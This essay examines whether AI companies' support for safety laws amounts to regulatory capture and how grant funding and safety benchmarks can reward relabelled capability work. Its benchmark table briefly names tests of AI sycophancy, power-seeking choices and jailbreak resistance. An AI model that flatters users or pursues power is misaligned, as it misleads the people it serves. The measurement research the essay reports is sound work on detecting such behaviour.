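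Safety rules often impose fixed costs, such as writing a report or hiring an auditor, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Compliance that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a developer that brings in $50 billion and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. If prices rose by 1% and sales held steady, the larger developer would gain a net $480 million a year and the smaller one would lose $19 million.

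A fixed cost doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, though, so it raises prices mainly by driving companies out or discouraging new ones. A company with $100 million in revenue is too small for its exit to move prices much. If one large developer won all its customers and kept half of their spending as profit, it would gain $50 million, against its own fixed cost of $20 million. If the customers split evenly among four large developers, each would gain only $12.5 million, less than the fixed cost. The strategy works best when a rule shuts out many small companies, or one that would have become a serious rival.

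If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the small company pays nothing and has no reason to raise its prices, so the large developer loses $20 million with no offsetting gain. A company that has just passed the threshold also has to pay the $20 million, which is 4% of its revenue. If it keeps 30% of each extra sale as profit, it needs about $67 million in new sales to make crossing the threshold worthwhile.

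### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, ahead of the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation themselves because the state can keep competitors out.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules often have respectable supporters too. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers benefited without having to argue for the bans themselves.

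A similar alliance formed in 2009, when health groups and Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, both supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to challenge a leading brand.

A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. If a rule prevents $1 billion of harm, costs the industry $200 million and moves another $100 million from small companies to large ones, society is still $800 million better off. The health groups' case for regulating cigarettes didn't depend on why Philip Morris agreed with them.

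A company's motives matter more for the details of a regulation. A bootlegger wants liquor stores closed on Sunday but doesn't want more police on the road. A company's real interests may therefore show in the provisions it fights for and the ones it tries to remove. AI complicates this because the same company can both believe in a rule and profit from it.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

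In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

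Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

Most of the people who joined the argument had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, runs xAI, a competing developer.

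Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes his claim that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Sacks also said a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval, as drivers wait at a Department of Motor Vehicles. Queues can hurt small companies badly, because a start-up with enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of it during a three-month wait, while a large developer could keep selling its older models.

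Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also notes that he has often stressed sparing smaller companies.

If the exemptions work, they answer the charge that Anthropic wants to bury start-ups in paperwork. They don't fully answer another version of the charge, which Sacks made in July. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objected to people labelling Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as products of intellectual property theft. He said the label would discourage American developers from using them, and cited Cursor and Thinking Machines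 as US start-ups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

A revenue threshold can't protect a start-up from losing a free model it builds on. If the model saves the company $30 million in training costs, a rule that makes the model unusable costs the company $30 million, even if it is exempt from every reporting duty. Anthropic would lose little, because it trains its own models. Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, so this part of the dispute depends on how he would address them.

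### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good test because AI companies took different sides on it. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer that spent less had no duties under the bill unless it spent at least $10 million modifying a covered model. Start-ups could also use a covered model without taking on its developer's duties.

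Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it, as did Musk, whose company xAI was also much smaller than Google. We would expect the opposite if the bill was a way for large companies to burden small ones. A cost of $20 million would have been about 0.015% of Meta's 2023 revenue and at least 2% of Anthropic's, which was still under $1 billion a year.

The bill could still have helped Anthropic against Meta, a large rival that gave away its models' weights. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models didn't enable a catastrophe. Preventing this is much harder when anybody can download a model and strip out its safeguards. Anthropic kept its weights private, so the duty would have burdened Meta more. Legislators eased part of the burden on companies that release their weights by requiring a shutdown switch only for copies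 the developer still controlled.

Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, the body it would have needed to capture, so its requests for changes don't look like an attempt at regulatory capture. It also wanted limits on early action by the state, which would have lowered the bill's costs for its competitors as well as for itself. Safety advocates could reasonably complain that Anthropic was weakening the bill, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

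Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He says he concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them hated it. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternatives and asking other companies what they objected to. The other companies decided that even the amended version was too strict. Anthropic then sent its cautious letter of support, and he called the governor to repeat the message.

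He also says he read the economics of regulatory capture at the time. He accepts that capture happens in some industries but thinks it makes almost no sense to apply the idea to AI, as critics do. His account is hard to check because much of the work was private, but it fits the public record of who supported and opposed the amended bill.

### SB 53 and the state laws after it

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and puts its main duties on large developers. A smaller company must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents only if it passes the threshold. Open-weight developers have the same publishing duties as others, and the law doesn't require them to control copies that other people have downloaded.

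Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. The law mostly requires companies to publish the kinds of documents that Anthropic and OpenAI already published, so it cost them little and gave neither company much advantage over the other.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lost provisions on safety and liability. Amodei says Anthropic had written a stronger draft, and that the bill's author compromised so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. If so, SB 53 is mild more because of what Anthropic's competitors would tolerate than because of what Anthropic wanted.

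Later state bills required more. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois law that requires outside safety audits. A theory of capture would predict that two leading companies support the same costly rule. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, fears the rules both companies favour could create an oligopoly. His warning deserves some weight because he would profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, although he also invests in other technology companies.

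The companies divided again over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with the others, and Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where his company has pushed for stronger laws than SB 53.

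If three assessments a year cost $15 million, they would be a tiny expense for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Shutting out small competitors would benefit all three companies, so it can't explain why only Anthropic is in favour. A better selfish explanation is that Anthropic expects outside evaluation to hurt Google and OpenAI more, perhaps because Anthropic has already paid for the necessary staff and systems or has less to hide.

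### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for federal law. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them, a frontier developer would have to:

- assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents
- submit its models to tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with the government able to block both release and internal use
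- admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors
- keep within limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models' capabilities, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. If such delays cost a large developer $100 million a year, Anthropic currently pays that and its competitors don't, but a law requiring them would make all the companies pay.

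This is a clear case of a company raising its rivals' costs, but a sincere company would want the same law. If it believes the delay is necessary and fears falling behind, it needs its competitors to delay too. Amodei makes this point when he warns that a single company's defection could put the public at risk. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from its request.

The design of the speed limit could be further evidence of whether a leading developer wants protection from rivals. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's score 80. If the law lets each company improve by 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind while the law lasts. If the law instead caps every company at 110, the challenger can catch up. A leader that wanted protection would argue for the first version. Amodei's phrase about moderating progress "across the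 industry" sounds more like the second, though legislators could write it either way.

A newcomer's compliance costs depend on which developers a bill covers. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 as a successor to their Great American AI Act, uses several tiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation. About five companies meet both thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

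The same post shows how generous exemptions can leave a gap. The earlier draft based its thresholds only on revenue, so a well-funded company with no sales could have trained a frontier model without any obligations under the bill. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up has raised a lot of money. The new bill requires any developer that passes the computing threshold to publish information and report incidents from the first day. This puts some burden on newcomers, but a developer's lack of customers doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

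| Measure | Who it covers | What a small newcomer owes | Effect on open-weight developers | Large developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Nothing below those limits | A duty of care that extends to altered copies | Anthropic cautiously for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing below the computing threshold, basic reporting above it | Same publishing duties as others | Anthropic for; OpenAI accepted it once it had passed |
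| Amodei's principles (2026) | Frontier AI companies, which a bill would have to define | Depends on the definition | The government could block a release before anyone downloads the model | Anthropic for |

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### The leaked draft

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators would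 have to register with the department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, the same kind of competition that undermined TRUSTe's seals.

The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory because cheap audits and a high threshold for blocking a model would lower costs for Anthropic's rivals too. It is better evidence for another kind of regulatory capture, in which a company publicly asks for strict rules and privately offers lawmakers milder ones.

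Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, denied that there was such a gap. He said the draft bill put the company's published framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz thought that offering such a weak starting point as late as September was a very bad sign. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced state laws.

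Amodei took responsibility in his December post. He said he hadn't read the draft, that it should never have looked like a complete bill, and that its limits on state law were too broad. He still says Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. The November proposals are stricter than the draft, but they came after the backlash, so they can't show what Anthropic would have asked for if nobody had leaked the draft.

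Amodei prefers court review to leaving decisions to an official's discretion. He argues that an agency that can block models at will doesn't need a careful procedure and may become lax, while one that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible, and it also suits a company that would rather face a court than an unfriendly official.

### OpenAI's changing requests

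When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI had the industry's most prominent product, and critics immediately suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from the same month, said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This exemption made the proposal less useful for holding back start-ups, but a licence could still have slowed the few companies close to overtaking OpenAI.

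OpenAI's later lobbying doesn't look like an effort to build such a barrier. It opposed SB 1047, proposed voluntary cooperation in 2025, accepted SB 53 after it passed, endorsed the Illinois audit law, and disagreed with Anthropic about Massachusetts. A company that saw licensing as protection from its rivals would probably have kept asking for it while it was ahead. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI, like most companies, accepts rules it can easily follow and opposes others.

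OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules fits this pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess models. The last three are harder to design, so the gap may not be deliberate. But if Congress had passed only the finished parts, OpenAI would have been freed from state law with few federal requirements in its place.

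### Export controls and licensing in practice

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without a safety law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls on 1 July, and Zimmermann reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the president's order on early government access to models says it creates none.

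If so, the first company to suffer from AI licensing was Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of plotting to benefit from it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. If the two models brought in a quarter of that, 19 days without them cost it about $600 million.

A company that helps create a powerful regulator can't be sure who will run it. Suppose Anthropic expected to gain $480 million from a friendly regulator, as in the earlier example, and to lose $600 million from a hostile one. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of a friendly regulator were at least 56%. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration by early 2026, so asking for that government to have the power to block models would have been a strange way to seek protection.

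An informal system can still favour large companies. A newcomer can't look up the standard it has to meet, while a company with lawyers and former officials on its staff can call someone and ask. The Institute for Law & AI objects to the government using legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI against a company without due process, and wants Congress to pass a proper law. Amodei similarly wants any power to block models to follow a well-defined procedure. After June, Anthropic would have good reason to want such a procedure whether or not it cared about safety.

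### Two models that complicate the story

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, describe how safety demands can help newcomers. The public watches famous companies closely, so they suffer badly if their models do something harmful. To avoid this, they give up some performance for safety. A new company attracts less attention and can concentrate on performance.

The researchers model training as a statistical problem with two goals and ask how much data a newcomer needs to compete. It can need far less than the established company has. For example, an established developer with unlimited data might be able to score 100 with users, but its safety training lowers this to 90. A newcomer that faces no pressure to train for safety needs only enough data to reach 90.

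In this model, a rule that applies only to large companies makes entry easier, which supports Amodei's defence of exemptions. But the model also implies that established companies have a motive for supporting regulation that Salop and Scheffman's condition could miss. If public scrutiny already forces a company to be careful, a law extending the same standard to everybody adds almost nothing to its costs and removes the newcomers' advantage. The public might still welcome such a law, since newcomers in this model gain customers partly by being less safe.

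*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines safety rules for different stages of production. One developer builds a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. A weak minimum that applies only to specialists can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

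This happens because the developer can leave more of the work to the specialist. Suppose that without a rule, the developer brings a model's safety to 6 and the specialist adds 1, for a total of 7. If the law requires specialists to reach 5, the developer might stop at 2, knowing that the specialist must add the other 3. The product then meets the legal standard but is less safe than it would be without the rule.

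Stronger rules on both companies can make both better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. A developer may therefore support regulation of itself out of self-interest, without harming any rival. The model also gives reason to be wary of developers who argue, as opponents of SB 1047 often did, that the law should regulate only the uses of AI. A weak law of that kind could shift the developer's safety costs to its customers.

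Neither paper measures real markets, but they show that knowing whether compliance is expensive isn't enough to work out who gains from a safety rule.

### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the most direct study of capture in AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in US AI policy. The specialists were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others, rather than to excessive rules.

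Fifteen of the 17 said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, or shaping which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These are impressions from a small group, gathered before the large election spending of 2026, and they don't show how much company influence changed any law.

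Control of information is especially hard to avoid in AI. Amodei argues that Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps the company see how a bill would work in practice, including any bad incentives it might create. He is probably right, but that experience also gives his company influence that a small start-up or a public interest group can't match. An official who has never seen a training run can't easily tell useful advice from advice that only sounds technical. The researchers recommend building expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding.

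### Observations that would separate capture from sincerity

A company's support for a rule it already follows is little evidence of its motives. Anthropic would give better evidence by supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. For example, it could support tighter limits on whichever company has the most capable model, while Anthropic is that company. OpenAI could give similar evidence by supporting Massachusetts-style evaluations, which it currently resists.

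Private documents would help even more. If a company's comments on draft bills matched its essays, it would be hard to accuse the company of saying one thing and lobbying for another. Legislators could publish the changes each company requested, clause by clause. Outsiders learned more about Anthropic's priorities from the leaked draft than from most of its public statements, because the company hadn't written the draft for them.

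Liability is another test, because a company seeking protection would ask for a law under which compliance shields it from lawsuits. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei rejects this in his November essay, saying that following AI legislation shouldn't excuse a company that fails to take reasonable care. If Congress offers the industry such a shield in 2027, Anthropic will have to decide whether to oppose it.

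As computing gets cheaper, a regulatory threshold based only on computing will reach much smaller companies. If the price of computing halves every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $25 million in four years. A developer that meant to exempt smaller companies would support raising the threshold, unless it could show that the cheaper models were still dangerous.

Market data will eventually provide evidence of whether the rules protect large developers. If they do, fewer companies should enter once the rules take effect, prices should rise faster than the cost of providing AI, and an unusual number of companies should report revenue just below $500 million. Economists could look for these effects by comparing developers above and below that threshold, but so few companies train frontier models that collecting enough data may take years.

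## Grants, publications and research careers

University groups and independent researchers need funders and reviewers to think their work matters. A grant-maker reads a proposal before the research is done, and a conference reviewer may read a paper years before anyone can tell whether it made AI less dangerous. Both therefore judge by the topic, the researcher's record and perhaps a score on a safety benchmark.

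### What a safety label is worth

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. The total for all the funders it lists is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

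Funders also offer computing power, which university groups often lack. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), planned to give up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Grants and publications also count towards the US visa for people of "extraordinary ability", and a record of safety work appeals to companies that prefer recruits who are concerned about AI safety. A paper on a general topic can compete for a place at a safety workshop if its introduction relates the topic to safety.

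Adding the safety label can take very little work. Suppose a researcher works on making language models answer questions more accurately. To present this as safety research, they might spend two days writing a new title, adding a page on the dangers of unreliable AI, and getting results on a benchmark with "truthful" in its name.

The Alignment Project's first round shows what those two days could be worth. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and awarded £27 million to 60 of them. The average grant was about £450,000, so the average application brought in nearly £34,000. A relabelled proposal with a quarter of the average chance of funding would have brought in more than £8,000 on average. The researcher can't pocket this money, but it pays for staff and equipment that would otherwise need other funding.

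### How three programmes choose and check

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted a 500-word description of the problem, a 500-word plan, a short budget and a list of up to five earlier outputs. Reviewers assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and usable in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. The 101 shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the programme, and a panel that excluded those experts assessed the results.

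In February 2026 the UK government announced the grants and said a second round was due to open (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the first round and Anthropic also supports the fund, so companies whose systems raise the risks are helping to pay for the research.

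Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a larger call that closed in May 2026. The foundation asked applicants for a plausible argument that their work would reduce risks from frontier AI, along with sound methods, a suitable team and a reasonable budget. EA Funds launched the third programme, the Transformative AI Fund, in 2026 with about $1 million. It is meant for people starting something new.

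| Programme | Size of grant | What the funder checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Progress against milestones before each monthly payment; a final report |
| Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Progress and spending each year, before it renews the money |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 | Plans public quarterly reports on what it funded and why, including assessments of impact |

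These checks make it hard to take grant money and do no work. But the Alignment Project checks whether a project achieved the agreed outcomes, and Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says renewal depends on progress towards the goals in the team's own proposal. A researcher who promised a benchmark and built one has met the goal, even if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

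Funders would find it hard to demand much more, because it may take ten years to learn whether a piece of research reduced risk, and a lot of good research fails. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few successes justifying the rest. A funder with that strategy can't treat a disappointing result as a sign that the researcher was pretending.

### Why the work often stays the same

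Funders usually hope that money will change what scientists study. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money that takes, using competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared how much money was offered, how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a 30% change in research direction would require about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity to earlier work had far more influence than money on who applied. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile.

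By this estimate, a $1 million safety grant won't persuade a typical scientist to change research direction by 30%. A scientist who wants the grant and likes their current work is better off continuing it and describing it as safety research, provided the funder accepts that description.

NIH scientists apparently couldn't count on that, or they would have applied for topics far from their own much more often. A heart specialist can't easily pass as an expert on brain tumours. AI safety is less clearly defined, because work that makes a model more accurate, more reliable or better at following instructions can count as safety. Many more researchers are therefore close enough to apply. But a machine learning researcher has no laboratory animals or microscopes to replace, so a real change of direction may cost much less than it does in biology.

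NIH grants temporarily changed what their recipients studied. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers and wrote papers closer to the NIH's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Swedish evidence is less encouraging. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, used software to compare 21 calls for proposals, issued by a research foundation between 2011 and 2018, with the titles and abstracts of scientists' papers. In the five years after a call, applicants' papers moved towards its topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than those of similar scientists who hadn't applied. This shift was small, and applicants who won funding didn't move significantly more than those who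 were rejected.

Mancuso and Broström expected applicants to shift because writing a proposal gives people new ideas and collaborators. Applicants may instead have learned the funder's vocabulary and kept using it. A comparison of titles and abstracts can't easily distinguish a new research programme from a new description of an old one.

Scientists are fairly open about tailoring their work to funding. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers from several countries and disciplines described choosing topics and methods that they thought would win money. Some also described using a large grant for a fashionable project to quietly support the research they cared about. A health researcher in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* said, "You position yourself where the funding is." None of this evidence comes from AI safety, but researchers in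 that field face the same incentive.

### Benchmark scores and publication

A researcher with a grant needs results to publish, and a higher safety score is easy to present. But a model may score higher just because it is more capable, as Ren and colleagues found with MT-Bench. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capability.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
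|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (researchers use it to study the supervision of advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
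| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

An improvement on a test that correlates negatively with capability, such as the sycophancy test, is better evidence of safety work, because switching to a more capable model would tend to lower the score. Several members of the team had helped create benchmarks that do well in this comparison, including MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, but some had also worked on ETHICS, which does badly.

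Whether a calibration score also rewards accuracy can depend on the formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, because it also rewards accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

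Careful researchers can test a safety method by comparing the same model with and without it. The Brier score works reasonably well for that, and TruthfulQA might too. But Ren and colleagues argue that such customs are weak. In research on how well image recognition handles blurred or noisy pictures, early papers used measures that corrected for capability, and later papers moved away from them. Google DeepMind has reported results on part of the bias test BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ included that part only for comparison.

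Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation to general capabilities. Journals and conferences could require this, which would remove much of the reward for presenting a capability gain as safety progress, because reviewers would see the correlation next to the claim.

### Impact statements and checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. This gave researchers who had never considered the subject a reason to do so, but it also gave all researchers a reason to write statements that sounded thoughtful, even if they had given the subject little thought.

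In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements by how positive, specific and certain the authors were, which kinds of impact they discussed (such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment), and how they proposed to address harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements and compared how authors in different fields, countries and types of institution engaged with the task. Such studies can show that a statement is vague or one-sided, but not whether writing it changed the research, which the authors had usually finished by then.

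NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, includes the current instructions. The conference rejects papers without a checklist. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about reproducibility, ethics and social impact, and justify each answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, but a "no" isn't generally a reason to reject a paper.

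Because of this leniency, some authors will probably answer "no" honestly. If a "no" led to rejection, almost everyone would answer "yes", and reviewers would learn nothing from the answers. But the leniency also means that authors gain little by doing the extra work that would let them answer "yes" truthfully.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) criticizes the checklist more harshly, saying that it "verifies intention, not execution". A longer checklist doesn't fix this. Someone who had invented their results could just as easily fill in REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that nineteen researchers agreed on. At NeurIPS 2024, authors could use an AI assistant to compare their checklist answers with the text of their paper. This helps honest authors catch omissions, but it can't verify that the experiments took place.

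### When everyone can write a good proposal

AI also helps people write grant proposals. Schmidt Sciences allows this, as long as the lead researcher takes responsibility for accuracy. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* analyses what happens when weak applicants gain more from this help than strong ones. Its main example is job applications, but grant proposals serve a similar purpose.

Suppose each extra level of polish in a proposal takes a strong researcher 6 units of effort and a weak one 10, and that standing out is worth 50 units of effort to either. Without AI, a strong researcher can add 5 levels with 30 units of effort. A weak one would need 50 to match this and would gain nothing, so the funder can tell them apart.

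Now suppose an AI subscription lowers the weak researcher's cost to 5 per unit. The strong researcher has to add 10 units to keep the weak one from matching the proposal. Those units would cost 60 by hand, or perhaps 52 with AI, including a subscription that the strong researcher hadn't previously found worth buying. Both are more than the 50 the strong researcher would gain, so strong and weak researchers submit equally polished proposals (they pool), and the funder can't tell them apart.

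Competition between AI companies can prevent pooling. If several companies sell the same tool, the subscription fee disappears and the price of use falls to the cost of computing. Strong researchers then use AI too, and if it lowers their cost to 4.5 per unit of polish, they can add the 10 units for 45 and stand out again. But everyone may still be worse off than before AI, because strong researchers have to produce twice as much extra polish to convey the same information.

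Funders can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised trial. In the model, this usually helps. But if a single company sells the AI tool, requiring more such evidence can lead the company to redesign its product for weaker applicants, and funders may end up knowing less.

The model has no data of its own, but it draws on research that found written job applications becoming less informative. In one study, employers responded by relying more on work histories. Funders could do the same, which would disadvantage newcomers to the field. The model also addresses ability rather than sincerity. A very able researcher with no interest in safety could use AI to write like a specialist without having read much of the literature.

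### The case for a broad label

Some funders want people from other fields to describe their work as safety research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in 2025 across 21 research areas. It required only a 300-word first application and encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. It also said that many researchers had already switched into safety and done valuable work. The Alignment Project funded people in mathematics and economics as well as computer science.

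This policy can succeed even if most newcomers never really change what they work on. Suppose a funder gives 20 newcomers $200,000 each, and 15 of them carry on with their old work under a new name. Even if the $3 million given to those 15 is wasted, the programme returns $5 million on $4 million if each of the other five produces something worth $1 million to the funder. Some of the old work may also prove useful, since a mathematician's existing work on how machines learn could turn out to be what safety researchers needed. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the NIH's targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the grants' extra cost.

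Funders also learn from weak proposals. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences complains that many safety tests are "brittle, highly correlated, or easy to 'train to'". In its 2026 call, it warned that proposals for new benchmarks would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark measures what it should. Applicants also had to explain what people would learn if the project failed, which is difficult to do for an old proposal with only a new title.

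The growth in funding could undo some of this learning. The *Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, so $1 billion a year comes to more than $14 million per person. EA Funds expects donations to grow faster than the number of organisations that can use them well. A funder in that position will find it harder to reject a plausible proposal.

### The missing evidence

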